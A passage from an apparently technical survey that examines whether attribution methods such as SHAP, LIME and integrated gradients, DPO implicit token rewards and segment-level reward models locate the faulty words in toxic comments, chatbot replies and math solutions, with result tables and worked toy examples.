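Averaging the gradient along the path matters because scores level off. Suppose a score equals 2x until x reaches 0.5 and then stays at 1, and an insult sits at x = 1. The gradient there is zero, as if the insult made no difference. Along the path from 0 to 1, however, the gradient is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1 and the insult gets the whole score. The shortcut Wu and colleagues used to estimate the effect of padding out each token, described earlier, is open to this error because it measures the gradient only at the end of the path. Integrated gradients takes little more computation, since Nguyen and colleagues needed only five steps.

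The method that takes the least computation uses attention, a set of weights inside many language models that control how much information the model takes from each word. Reading these weights requires no extra runs of the model. But they are never negative, so they can't separate a word that raised the score from one that lowered it, and training doesn't ensure that they reflect how much each word affected the score.

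Researchers still use most of these methods. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), for instance, applies deletion, SHAP and integrated gradients to find the words in a prompt that make a language model refuse to answer.

### What the methods found in toxic comments

Most teams in the SemEval-2021 contest trained their systems on the marked spans. A few took the harder route and trained a classifier only on whole posts labelled toxic or not, used attribution to give every word a share, and marked the words whose shares passed a threshold. Pavlopoulos and colleagues collected the results:

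| Method | Learned from marked spans | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Marking characters at random | no | 12.2 |
| LSTM classifier, word deletion | no | 38.3 |
| Word list drawn from whole-post labels | no | 41.6 |
| LSTM classifiers, attention (two teams) | no | 49.7 and 50.1 |
| Logistic regression, LIME | no | 58.9 |
| Support vector machine, LIME | no | 59.2 |
| BERT classifier, SHAP | no | 59.9 |
| Word list drawn from marked spans | yes | 65.0 |
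| Winning system | yes | 70.8 |

One team tested both deletion and attention using LSTM classifiers, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word. Attention scored 12 points higher. The problem with repeated insults may partly explain the gap, though we can't confirm that from the team's results.

The 59.9 for SHAP is an average that includes the fifth of posts with no agreed span, where a system scores 1 for marking nothing. Its average F1 on the other posts was between 50 and 75 percent, depending on how many of the posts with no agreed span it left unmarked, which is respectable for a method trained without any marked spans.

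BERT with SHAP did only one point better than logistic regression with LIME, which makes the BERT result less impressive. Logistic regression is a very simple classifier that gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. LIME more or less recovers those weights, so the combination amounts to a list of offensive words learned from whole-post labels. Although BERT can use context, most of what attribution recovered in this contest could have come from knowing which words are usually rude.

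That kind of knowledge helps on this data because most of the spans are single words. The better word list had higher precision than the winning system, and extending it with related words lowered its F1. Other lists did worse. On the ToxicSpans collection, a cruder list of every word that appeared in a marked training span scored 41.0 percent, well below the better of the two attribution systems tested there. A list taken from HateXplain's marked passages scored 10.6 percent, barely above the 7.3 percent for random marking.

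These results are old, and the classifiers are tiny by current standards. A newer one might have learned much more about context, but the evidence on whether better classifiers are also better at locating the words that caused a score is discouraging.

### Better classifiers that locate worse

In their work on ToxicSpans, Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) trained two classifiers, BERT and a BiLSTM, on the same whole-post labels and used attention to find the toxic words. A BiLSTM is an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. They measured classification by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic post above a random harmless one.

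| System | AUC (%) | Span F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention | 96.1 | 49.1 |
| BiLSTM, attention | 90.9 | 57.7 |
| BiLSTM, attention, 80,000 extra posts | 94.2 | 58.8 |
| BiLSTM trained on marked spans | – | 58.9 |
| BERT trained on marked spans | – | 59.7 |
| SpanBERT trained on marked spans | – | 63.0 |

Clearly, BERT was better at classifying posts but worse at locating the toxic words. Its location score of 49.1 percent is about what a system would get on ToxicSpans by never marking anything. The researchers used posts with marked spans to tune the threshold for marking a word. If BERT's attention was uninformative, that tuning could well have pushed the threshold so high that the system marked nothing in most posts.

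The most likely cause is the way the researchers read attention from BERT. In the BiLSTM, a single set of attention weights decides how much each word contributes to the summary that the classifier uses, so a word with a high weight could at least have affected the result. BERT has many layers, each with several sets of weights, and the researchers averaged the sets in the last layer. By that stage, earlier layers have mixed information from across the post into every position, so a high weight on "the" may reflect an insult three words earlier. Training may also have played a part, because the BiLSTM learned to predict the share of raters who found a post toxic, which is more informative than a yes or no.

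The third row of the table supports this reading. With 80,000 extra posts, the BiLSTM got better at classifying and slightly better at locating, and nearly matched the BiLSTM trained on marked spans. So improving a classifier doesn't necessarily make its attributions worse.

The newer *ToxiTrace* (Li, Shou and colleagues, 2026) compares the methods on a single classifier, which removes the differences between models. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on whole Chinese texts and tested it on 2,533 texts with marked toxic spans. Attention got an F1 of 33.2 percent over characters, LIME 47.9 and integrated gradients 49.9. LIME highlighted too much. It found 82 percent of the marked characters, but only 34 percent of what it highlighted was right. Integrated gradients highlighted too little, finding only 37 percent of the marked characters, though 76 percent of what it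 highlighted was right.

Both mistakes partly reflect the last step, turning token scores into a highlight. Li and colleagues used another gradient-based score and got an F1 of 43.0 when they marked the 15 percent of tokens with the highest values. With the same classifier, the F1 rose to 55.2 when they marked continuous stretches with high values instead. The gain may be unusually large in Chinese, because these models process single characters, and highlighting scattered characters is of little use. Still, a low F1 doesn't always mean that the attributions were in the wrong place.

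It would be convenient if attention were the whole problem, but results with SHAP show the same mismatch. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a smaller and a larger version of the same model to recognize unsafe prompts. They then compared SHAP's highlights with word labels:

| Collection of prompts | Classification F1, smaller / larger (%) | SHAP highlights F1, smaller / larger (%) | Larger model trained on word labels, F1 (%) |
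|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.4 / 87.4 | 41.1 / 45.9 | 69.5 |
| WildGuardMix | 87.2 / 87.1 | 33.4 / 39.9 | 70.4 |
| ToxicChat | 76.6 / 74.5 | 11.8 / 21.5 | 45.5 |

On ToxicChat, the larger model was slightly worse at classifying prompts, but SHAP's highlights for it were nearly twice as good. On the other two collections, the models classified equally well, but the quality of SHAP's highlights still differed. GPT-4o-mini, not people, made the word labels, and the models in the last column had an advantage over SHAP because they learned from labels of the same kind. The texts are also users' prompts, not outputs. None of this explains why SHAP's highlights should be better for one of two equally good classifiers.

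The training task is a plausible explanation. A model needs only one sufficient clue to label a whole text correctly, so once it detects "idiot", training doesn't reward it for also detecting "stupid". The clue needn't even be an offensive word if some topic or style usually goes with abuse. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that their classifier learned to detect the more obvious toxic expressions from whole-text labels, but needed spans suggested by a language model to cover a wider range.

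### Toxicity that the model misses

Attribution can only divide a score that the model has given. If a sarcastic comment gets a toxicity score of 0.04 and a blank text gets 0.01, the words share only 0.03 between them, however vicious the comment is. Some words might still get large positive shares that are cancelled by large negative ones, but usually most shares will be small.

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked at such cases in a RoBERTa classifier trained on 20,000 comments from Civil Comments. The classifier was right on 94 percent of its test comments, but calling every comment harmless would have been right on 92 percent, and it missed 120 of the 316 toxic ones. The missed comments tended to be indirect or rhetorical, and their attributions were weak and spread over many words.

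For false alarms, by contrast, SHAP often put most of the weight on one or two charged words. For example, the classifier flagged a sarcastic remark about "Lady" Hillary looking down on the "deplorable masses", which the human raters hadn't considered toxic. Integrated gradients tended to spread the weight more widely than SHAP for the same classifier, so the two methods could give a moderator different explanations of the same decision.

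Dhara and Sheth picked individual cases to describe and didn't score them against marked spans, so we don't know how often these patterns occur. If the patterns hold up, a sharp highlight would be a poor sign that the model is right, because sharp highlights appear on both plain insults and false alarms. Subtle abuse, where moderators most need help, produces hardly any highlight.

The opposite problem arises when a reply gets a low score for something it leaves out. The shares that a method like SHAP assigns to words still have to add up to the total. In the reply that recommends ibuprofen to someone on warfarin, the method would have to spread the penalty for the missing warning over the words that are there.

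### Reward models trained on preferences

The classifiers so far learned from labels such as "toxic", so a blank text has an obvious score, close to zero. A reward model learns only which of two replies is better, so its zero point is arbitrary, and a blank text counts as a bad reply. Suppose a reward model gives a blank answer to the sourdough question −4.0. The rude reply, at −1.8, is then 2.2 points better, so its words receive a total of 2.2 points of credit, even if the insult's own share is negative. If the blank reply scored 0, the same words would receive a total of 1.8 points of blame. Comparing the rude reply with the version that lacks the insult, at +2.1, would assign the whole difference of 3.9 to the nine offending words, but someone would have to find the insult first.

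Another difficulty is that reward models are trained on complete, fluent replies, but SHAP uses them to score replies with words blanked out. Cao and colleagues, who replaced the missing words with spaces, list among their method's limitations the assumption that a reward model can score partial texts sensibly. Nikulkov found that ordinary reward models did little better than chance on the first halves of replies, which is a reason to doubt this assumption.

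Cao and colleagues wanted to speed up training by spreading the reward for a whole text over its parts. Their one printed example is a sentence about a film that was at first "disturbing to sit through" but turned out to be powerful and moving. The reward in this example came from a classifier of positive and negative reviews. The method sensibly gave +4.0 to "moving" and +2.2 to "powerful", but it gave only −0.5 to "disturbing" and −1.8 to "sit". A person asked to mark the negative part would start with "disturbing". The phrase as a whole did get a negative score, so the method found roughly the right part of the sentence. An older method that used attention gave much of the credit to the final full stop.

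On tasks with rewards from real preference models, training with Shapley values gave better results than training with one reward at the end. A language model judge chose the summaries from Shapley training 61 percent of the time and the answers to instructions 56 percent of the time. Cao and colleagues did not compare the Shapley values with any human annotations.

Koo and colleagues tried SHAP and LIME on preference-trained reward models for much the same purpose. Almost all their versions put noticeable weight on the last token. They suspect this is because a reward model learns to produce its score there. That weight doesn't help find a fault, even if it accurately describes how the model works. They also note that the results of such methods often don't match what people consider relevant.

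Their way of turning shares into rewards shows that successful training is little evidence that a method has found the words responsible. They pass the shares through a softmax, which makes them all positive and gives the largest portion to the highest share, and then multiply by the reward for the whole reply. If that reward is negative, the most helpful words receive most of the penalty. With the invented numbers for the bread reply, "cold" at +0.5 would get about thirty times the penalty of "stupid" at −2.9. Even so, using LIME shares this way raised the trained model's win rate against its starting point from 48.7 to 54.4 percent on one dataset.

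Wu and colleagues use each token's share of the influence more cautiously. Every token in a reasoning step gets the step's full reward, plus a bonus of half that reward multiplied by the token's share. A token with a tenth of the influence gets 1.05 times the step's reward, and a token with none gets 1.0 times. They explain that the attributions can be noisy and that the fixed part of the reward limits the effect of that noise.

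Nguyen and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a preference directly. They took a language model, not a reward model, and asked which words of its input made it favour a good answer over a bad one:

f(x) = log P(good answer | x) − log P(bad answer | x).

Blanking out the words with the most negative shares made the tested models favour the good answer considerably more, so the shares did identify influential words. But those words are in the question, and the method as it was used can't locate a fault in the answer.

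*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) is the study closest to this question. Oprea and Bâra trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences between chatbots' replies, and ran SHAP and LIME on examples. In one conversation, a user says that getting drunk feels good. The preferred reply suggests deep breaths and mindfulness instead of alcohol. The rejected one begins "I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake" and asks how the user feels without alcohol.

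| Word | SHAP share in the preferred reply | SHAP share in the rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| alcohol | +0.72 | +0.14 |
| mindfulness | +0.29 | – |
| using | +0.29 | – |
| glad | – | +0.09 |
| enjoying | – | −0.03 |
| feel | – | −0.08 |
| drink | – | −0.14 |
| emotions | −0.15 | – |

"Alcohol" is the most favourable word in both replies, although one discourages drinking and the other congratulates the user on it. Oprea and Bâra conclude that the model responds to how a word is framed, not just to the word itself. That is possible, because Shapley values divide the effect of a combination of words among its members, so "alcohol" could be credited with an effect that belongs to "instead of turning to alcohol". But then a reader can't work out from the word's value what raised the model's score.

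The largest negative shares fall on "feel" and "drink", which appear only in the reply's sensible closing question. Most people would locate the fault in the opening congratulation, but "glad" counts in the reply's favour and "enjoying" hardly counts against it, so anyone who used these shares to edit the reply would cut the wrong sentence.

Some of the shares are also less precise than they look. "Mindfulness" and "using" have the same share to four decimal places, as do "deep" and "breaths". The software probably valued each phrase as a block and split the result evenly. A second example, analysed with LIME, looks more sensible. In a reply about tricking a schoolmate out of a wallet or phone, the most negative words were "gullible", "wallet" and "phone". Two conversations are too few to settle the question, and no one had marked the faulty passages in either.

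No published study appears to have directly tested a current preference-trained reward model against ToxicSpans or HateXplain. The test would not be hard to run, because both collections are public and SHAP works with any model that outputs a number. However, the comments aren't replies to requests, so a reward model might score them lower for irrelevance as well as for insults. Pavlopoulos and colleagues ran 2,778 toxic comments through their span detector, and each of these comments has a civil rewrite. Comparing each comment with its rewrite, instead of with a blank text, would cancel much of the penalty for irrelevance.

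## Do token-level rewards learned from preferences fall on the faulty words?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives every token an implicit reward without a separate attribution method. The rewards in a reply add up to a total that reflects people's choices. But many ways of dividing that total fit the same choices, and DPO's division can penalize a harmless word that leads up to an insult. Most of the evidence from real preference training consists of single examples. Better measurements come from mathematics, where it is much clearer which step is wrong.

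### Where the implicit reward comes from

Preference training tries to raise the reward of a model's replies without moving the model too far from where it started. The starting point is called the reference model. In symbols, the aim is a policy π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the reply and r the reward. KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. The policy that does this best has a known form:

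π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two replies to the same prompt. DPO puts the remaining term into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward model's score, and adjusts the policy until the formula fits people's choices.

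Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, that term is a sum:

β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σ_t β log [π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)].

Here y_t is token number t and y_<t is everything before it. Each term in the sum is one token's implicit reward.

The training loss depends only on the sums, which causes a problem that Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, point out for any reward that adds up over steps. If S is the total for a reply and r_t is one of its terms, then S changes by exactly as much as r_t does, and so

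∂loss / ∂r_t = ∂loss / ∂S for every t.

When the rude bread reply loses a single comparison, training therefore pushes the terms for all its words down equally hard, much as GRPO does. Only many comparisons can separate the faulty words from the rest.

### One total, many divisions

Take two three-token replies to the same prompt, "You are stupid" and "You are close", and suppose that people choose the second 95 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the totals must then be about 3 points apart. All three of these divisions fit:

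| Division | You | are | stupid | close | Total for "You are stupid" | Total for "You are close" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −2 | −1 | +2 | −3 | 0 |
| C | −3 | 0 | 0 | +3 | −3 | 0 |

Most people would accept A. In C, the whole penalty falls on "You", and a positive reward on "close" offsets it. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish the rows, because all three have the same total.

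The general rule lets us attach any number Φ to each unfinished text, as long as Φ is zero for finished ones, and change the token rewards to

r′(token) = r(token) + Φ(text after the token) − Φ(text before it).

When we add up the token rewards in a reply, the Φ terms cancel except for the one attached to the prompt, which is the same for every reply to that prompt. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat rewards that differ only by these terms as equivalent, because they lead to the same best policy and the same preferences. Shapley values choose one way to divide the reward among tokens by adding rules about what counts as a fair share, but a record of people's choices contains no such rules.

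The choices do determine that, after "You are", finishing with "stupid" is 3 points worse than finishing with "close", a gap that is the same in every row.

### The division that DPO chooses

DPO arrives at one particular division. Rafailov and colleagues show that, for the best policy, each token's implicit reward satisfies

β log [π*(token) / π_ref(token)] = r(token) + V(text after the token) − V(text before it).

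V, the value of an unfinished reply, is roughly the total reward expected from the rest of the reply under the best policy, minus the penalty for departing from the reference model. The right-hand side is called the token's advantage, the amount by which the token improves or worsens the reply's prospects. When people judge only whole replies, we can treat r(token) as zero until the last token, so all the implicit rewards before the last token come from changes in V.

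As with forecasts of the final score, some of the blame can then fall on the words that lead up to an insult. Suppose a shortened bread reply has reached "but you are". The reference model continues with "nearly there" 90 percent of the time and "clearly" 10 percent of the time. After "clearly" comes either "stupid" or "improving". The insult has a reward of −3, the other endings have 0, and β is 1. The implicit rewards then depend on how often the reference model follows "clearly" with "stupid":

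| How often "stupid" follows "clearly" | Implicit reward of "clearly" | Implicit reward of "stupid" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | −0.09 | −2.90 |
| 50 percent | −0.60 | −2.36 |
| 90 percent | −1.84 | −1.07 |
| always | −2.90 | 0 |

People dislike the same thing in every row. But in the third row, most of the penalty falls on "clearly", because the insult is nearly certain once that word appears. Training cuts the probability of "clearly" from 10 percent to 1.6 percent, but cuts the probability of "stupid" after it only from 90 percent to 31 percent. In the last row, "stupid" gets no penalty at all, because the model can't continue with any other word.

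This is a sensible way to train a policy, because an insult is easiest to avoid before it starts, but it is a poor way to mark where the insult is. The highlight also depends on the probabilities the reference model assigns to each token, so two developers with identical preference data but different reference models could get different highlights for the same reply.

Something similar seems to happen inside faulty passages. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that during DPO training, a model typically gave the first token of a wrong passage a low probability and the later tokens much higher ones, because they followed naturally from the first. This evidence is indirect because implicit rewards are based on the ratio of these probabilities to the reference model's, not on the probabilities alone.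 If implicit rewards behave the same way, a highlight based on them would catch the start of "too stupid to read a recipe" and miss the rest.

The sign of an implicit reward is hard to interpret too. Averaged over tokens that the reference model would write, the reward equals −β × KL(π_ref, π), which is negative whenever the two models differ. Rafailov and colleagues found that when developers first train the model on example replies, as they usually do, the total rewards for both chosen and rejected replies fall below zero during DPO, while the gap between them grows. A negative reward therefore doesn't show that people disliked a token, and anyone who wants to highlight faulty tokens has to choose a threshold.

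### What the implicit rewards looked like in practice

The best-known evidence in favour of DPO is an illustration. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the offer from $38,000 for an entry-level position to $250,000 for a management position. When they coloured the tokens by implicit reward, the false salary and the false job level stood out, while the other tokens' values barely changed. The second error stood out even though it came after the first. This is the pattern we would want, and the model learned it from preferences between whole summaries.

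But the researchers had planted the errors themselves, and they judged the result by eye. They describe it as an early sign and say a larger study is needed.

Jiang and colleagues give an example that looks less favourable. The prompt asks for the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 to be sorted in descending order, and for the first number in the sorted list. They report that DPO gave nearly uniform rewards across the tokens of both replies, although a few wrong tokens in the rejected reply, such as "13", got lower rewards. Their own method gave a clearer contrast. It has a language model rewrite only the wrong parts of the rejected reply, then gives the changed tokens extra weight in training. Much of the information about where the errors are therefore comes from the model that did the rewriting.

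In both illustrations, at least some wrong tokens scored lower than their neighbours, though the illustrations differ on how far those tokens stood out. Neither shows how often this happens. Jiang and colleagues did measure how often the total for a whole reply was right. On held-out pairs, the chosen reply had the higher total 72.2 percent of the time with DPO and 73.6 percent with their method. The totals therefore ranked the two replies wrongly in more than a quarter of pairs, and dividing a wrong total among the tokens is unlikely to help much in finding the fault.

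Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked how the implicit rewards changed during training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO on 2,000 examples and recorded the rewards on 200 samples at 15 points. At each point, they selected the 20 percent of tokens with the largest implicit rewards in absolute value. Only 56 percent of the tokens selected early in training were also selected late in training. That is well above the 20 percent expected by chance, but if someone used these rewards to highlight tokens, nearly half of the highlighted tokens would change with a later version of the same model.

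Zhao and colleagues note that earlier work had found large implicit rewards on punctuation and line breaks. They argue that this noise is limited to early training, because the ranking of tokens gradually stabilizes. I would put less weight on that stabilization than they do, because they measured it as a correlation with the final model, which has to reach 1 at the end whether the final ranking is good or bad. Comparing the final rankings from two training runs with different random seeds would be more informative.

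The implicit rewards also fluctuated most where the reference model was unsure what to write next, with a rank correlation of 0.86. A large implicit reward can therefore mean that people care about a word, or only that many other words could have been used there. To account for this, the paper's method uses a small network to set each token's training weight based on the size of its implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty. In a separate run, those learned weights shifted even more than the rewards had, with an overlap of 33.6 percent between the early and final top groups.

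An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the method won 50.6 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, against 40.8 percent with ordinary DPO, but its score on MT-Bench, another test, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare the weights with faults that people had marked. They acknowledge that the reward could be divided among tokens in other ways, and use DPO's division because anyone with the same two models can reproduce it.

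### Finding the wrong step in a calculation

Mathematical solutions make a cleaner test because the location of an error doesn't depend on the annotator's opinions or tastes. If a solution says that 7 × 8 is 54 and everything before that is right, the error is in that multiplication.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) learned token rewards from worked solutions instead of preferences, by training a classifier to separate good solutions from bad ones. The good ones were expert solutions and model-written solutions that reached the same answer as the expert. The bad ones were model-written solutions with a different answer and expert solutions that the researchers had corrupted. In the "dense" version they gave every token its solution's label, and in the "interval" version they labelled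 only one token in every 15.

For the test, they took correct solutions to school-level word problems and planted one error in each by changing a number or swapping an operator. They left the final answer alone, so it gave nothing away. The predicted location was the point where the reward fell most sharply from one token to the next. Chance levels, which follow from the gains they report, are in brackets:

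| Base model | Dense, within 1 token (%) | Dense, within 7 tokens (%) | Interval, within 7 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6 (11.4) | 54.9 (31.3) | 65.5 (52.3) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8 (12.1) | 80.6 (33.1) | 86.1 (56.0) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0 (11.7) | 70.3 (31.8) | 78.9 (52.9) |

The paper's headline figure is 86.1 percent, but guessing would have scored 56 percent on that measure. The 65.8 percent in the first column is more impressive because it is more than five times chance. So token rewards can locate a planted error quite precisely even when no one has labelled its position.

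The design made the task easier because the classifier had already seen corrupted solutions in training and every test solution contained exactly one error. A method that always picks the sharpest fall can't raise a false alarm when every solution has an error, but it would on most replies from a decent chatbot, because they contain no insult.

In the same experiments, how well a reward located errors again didn't match how well it worked for training. When Fanconi and colleagues used the rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained with the dense version answered 38.4 percent of the word problems correctly. The model trained with a single reward at the end, which can't locate anything, answered 85.8 percent correctly.

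### ProcessBench and the problem of the last step

Jia and colleagues used ProcessBench, a harder test with natural errors. It contains about 3,400 solutions to mathematical problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, and people have marked the first wrong step in each flawed solution. A system must identify that exact step, or report no error if the solution is sound. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, so a system that never marks anything gets zero, unlike on ToxicSpans.

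Their reward model learned only from whether each solution's final answer was right. For each step t it outputs p_t, the probability that the solution contains an error by that point. Training combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

prediction = Σ_t w_t p_t, where w_t = exp(p_t / α) / Σ_j exp(p_j / α).

The steps with the highest predicted error probabilities get the most weight, and a smaller α makes the difference larger. Suppose a solution has four steps with error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. With α at 1, the last two steps get 69 percent of the weight and the prediction is 0.65. With α at 0.2, they get 98 percent and the prediction is 0.89. Unlike simple addition, the formula reflects the idea that one bad step spoils a solution.

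Jia and colleagues also tried taking the highest p_t as the prediction, but the model soon produced meaningful values only at the last step. At that step its input included the whole solution, so it could predict the verdict without locating the error. The weighted version prevents this by giving every step some of the weight.

These are the average scores on ProcessBench for reward models built on two small language models:

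| Method | What it learns from | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathShepherd | whether sampled continuations of each step reach the right answer | 21.8 | 27.8 |
| ImplicitPRM | final answers, through summed implicit rewards | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| PQM | a ranking of steps, using an estimate of the first error | 30.2 | 38.1 |
| Jia and colleagues' method | final answers, through the weighted sum | 37.6 | 40.2 |

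ImplicitPRM is the closest of these to DPO. It uses the same log-ratio of trained to reference probability, but learns from answers marked right or wrong instead of preference pairs. Its scores of 31 to 33 suggest that implicit rewards carry some information about where errors are, but not enough to rely on. The gap between ImplicitPRM and the new method also varies across the benchmark. On Omni-MATH, one of the two harder parts, ImplicitPRM scored higher with the larger model, at 25.1 compared with 19.9.

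MathShepherd's low scores fit the earlier example of "clearly". MathShepherd scores a step by what tends to follow it, so a sound step that often leads to later mistakes can score poorly. Jia and colleagues say this is why such scores make the real error hard to find.

Another experiment replaced the final-answer labels with human judgements of whether a solution contained any error. With α at 0.2, the model trained on these judgements located errors almost as well as one trained on a label for every step. Faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer, so the final answer is a noisy measure of whether the steps are sound. A more accurate label for the whole solution seems to make up for much of the lack of step labels.

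### A value at every position

A reward model can also give each token its own number without judging that token. Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, worked with a language model that refines all the tokens of an answer together instead of writing them in order. They trained a second network to predict, at every token position, whether an automatic checker would accept the finished answer. Training with these predictions raised the language model's accuracy on Game24, a puzzle about reaching 24 with four given numbers, from 44.0 to 58.2 percent, compared with 51.2 percent when the network made one prediction for the whole answer.

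However, the network was trained to predict the verdict on the whole answer at every position. If a Sudoku grid has one wrong digit, the target is "wrong" at that digit and at all the correct ones. The prediction at each position can also use the rest of the grid, so a perfect network could output the same low value everywhere. When the values differ, the lowest one may show only where the network could most easily tell that the answer would fail. Values that vary by position can therefore be useful for training without identifying the error.

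### From wrong steps to insults

The planted-error test would be easy to adapt to value violations. Researchers could insert an insult into a few thousand polite replies, check whether the implicit reward falls most sharply at the insult, and include untouched replies to count false alarms. The altered job summary was in effect one case of this test, with false statements instead of insults. None of the studies above compared implicit rewards with passages people had marked as toxic or hateful.

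The rule that one bad step spoils the whole also suits some values. A reply is insulting if any sentence in it is insulting, so the label "contains an insult" works like the label "contains an error". Preferences don't follow this rule, because people could easily prefer the rude bread reply to a polite one that recommends boiling the starter. That comparison would raise the implicit reward of "stupid". If the results from mathematics carry over, asking people whether a reply contains a particular fault should locate the fault better than asking which of two replies they prefer, even if nobody marks a word.

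Looking for the first error carries over less well to value violations. In a math solution, a wrong step usually undermines everything after it, so ProcessBench can ignore the rest. An insult doesn't make the advice about fresh flour any worse, and a second insult later in the text is a separate fault. A model that predicts whether the text so far contains a violation wouldn't flag the second insult separately, because the answer is already yes after the first. Annotators also agree much less about insults and hate than about arithmetic, so even a perfect method would be judged against less certain labels.

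Omissions are the one case where the advantage might work better than a human highlight. While the reply to the person on warfarin is still going, V includes the chance that the missing warning will come. When the reply ends without it, V drops, and the penalty falls on the token that ends the reply. If the model usually gives such warnings right after naming a drug, much of the penalty would fall earlier, where the reply moves on from ibuprofen, which is about where an editor would insert the warning.

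## Do reward models trained on marked passages find the right ones?

Reward models trained on marked passages often find the right ones when the text resembles their training data, but the best-known of these models locate faults only to the nearest sentence or clause. Models trained to tag toxic spans lose around half of their score on a different kind of text. In addition, much of the newer training data marks something other than the fault itself, such as the point where a reply turns harmful or the words that differ from a better reply.

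### Segments in place of spans

Wu and colleagues trained their 2023 reward models on QA-Feedback, a set of annotated answers to factual questions. A small language model, T5-large, wrote the answers with the help of Wikipedia passages. Fifteen workers who had passed a qualifying task then marked the faults in about 3,350 of them. Marking took about six minutes per question, the same time the workers needed to compare four answers to one question without marking anything.

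| Fault | Unit the reward model judges | Agreement between two workers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83 |
| False or unsupported by the passages | sentence | 92 |
| Missing information | whole answer | 85 |

Workers had instructions to keep each marked span as short as possible, but when two workers marked the same 300 answers, they rarely agreed on the exact boundaries. Wu and colleagues therefore converted the marks into labels for whole segments, counting a segment as faulty if any marked span overlapped it, so their reward models never learned exact boundaries.

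In the rude bread reply, splitting at the comma works well. It isolates "but you are clearly too stupid to read a recipe", which is only one word longer than the insult. The whole sentence has 18 words, and half of them are harmless.

The relevance and factuality models both use a language model called Longformer. Its input is the question and the answer, with a separator before each segment, and at each separator it predicts whether the next segment contains a fault. The factuality model's input also includes the Wikipedia passages. The completeness model was trained on pairs of answers and gives each answer a single score.

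In training, the reward for token t combines all three:

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j [1 if t ends segment j, otherwise 0] × w_k × R_k(j) − β log [P(token) / P_init(token)].

R_k(j) is the score that reward model k gives segment j, and w_k is that model's weight. The first two models give +1 to a sound segment and −1 to a faulty one. The last term penalizes the policy model for moving away from its starting point.

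Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The reply begins "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes", which is relevant (+0.3) but false (−0.5). The full stop therefore receives a total of −0.2, although the wrong word is "longer", seven words earlier. PPO, the training algorithm, has to spread the penalty back from there. The separate scores still show a reader that the sentence is on topic but wrong, which one overall score can't do.

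### How good the segment verdicts were

The relevance model had an F1 of 68.5 percent for faulty segments and the factuality model 67.5 percent, but the relevance score is much easier to reach. In the training labels, 48 percent of the sentence parts had a relevance fault, so a model that flagged every part would get an F1 of about 65 percent. Only 32 percent of the sentences had a factual fault, so flagging every sentence would give about 48 percent.

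Kappa allows a fairer comparison because it corrects for chance agreement. If the test answers had faults at the same rates, the published figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.39 between the relevance model and the workers, and 0.51 for the factuality model. For two workers judging relevance, kappa is about 0.66. Both models therefore learned something about where the faults were, but the relevance model agreed with the workers much less than the workers agreed with one another.

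Wu and colleagues read 20 segments that the relevance model had labeled differently from the workers, and all 20 contained background information that might or might not have belonged in the answer. The factuality model did poorly on sentences that paraphrased a passage instead of copying it, but it detected more than 80 percent of the false direct answers.

The uncertainty about background information also affected training. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, the policy model's answers became about a third shorter, and the share of their sentences that passed the factuality model fell from 86 to 76 percent. They suggest that the relevance reward makes the policy model draw less on the passages, which leads to more factual errors.

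### Toxicity as a difference between two scores

For toxicity, Wu and colleagues didn't use marked text, only the change in the Perspective classifier's score as each sentence is added. This works for a plain insult among harmless sentences. It goes wrong when a sentence is offensive only because of another one, as in this invented example:

> Rats always come back once you stop putting down poison. The new tenants moved in on Monday.

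Suppose Perspective gives 0 to an empty text, 0.08 to the first sentence alone and 0.72 to both sentences together. Suppose also that if the sentence about the tenants came first, it would score 0.01 alone and the pair would still score 0.72.

| Order | Reward for the sentence about rats | Reward for the sentence about tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Rats first | −0.08 | −0.64 |
| Tenants first | −0.71 | −0.01 |

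In the first row, the method assigns almost all the blame to a plain statement about moving in. The insult comes from the sentences combined, but the method always assigns the blame to whichever sentence completes it.

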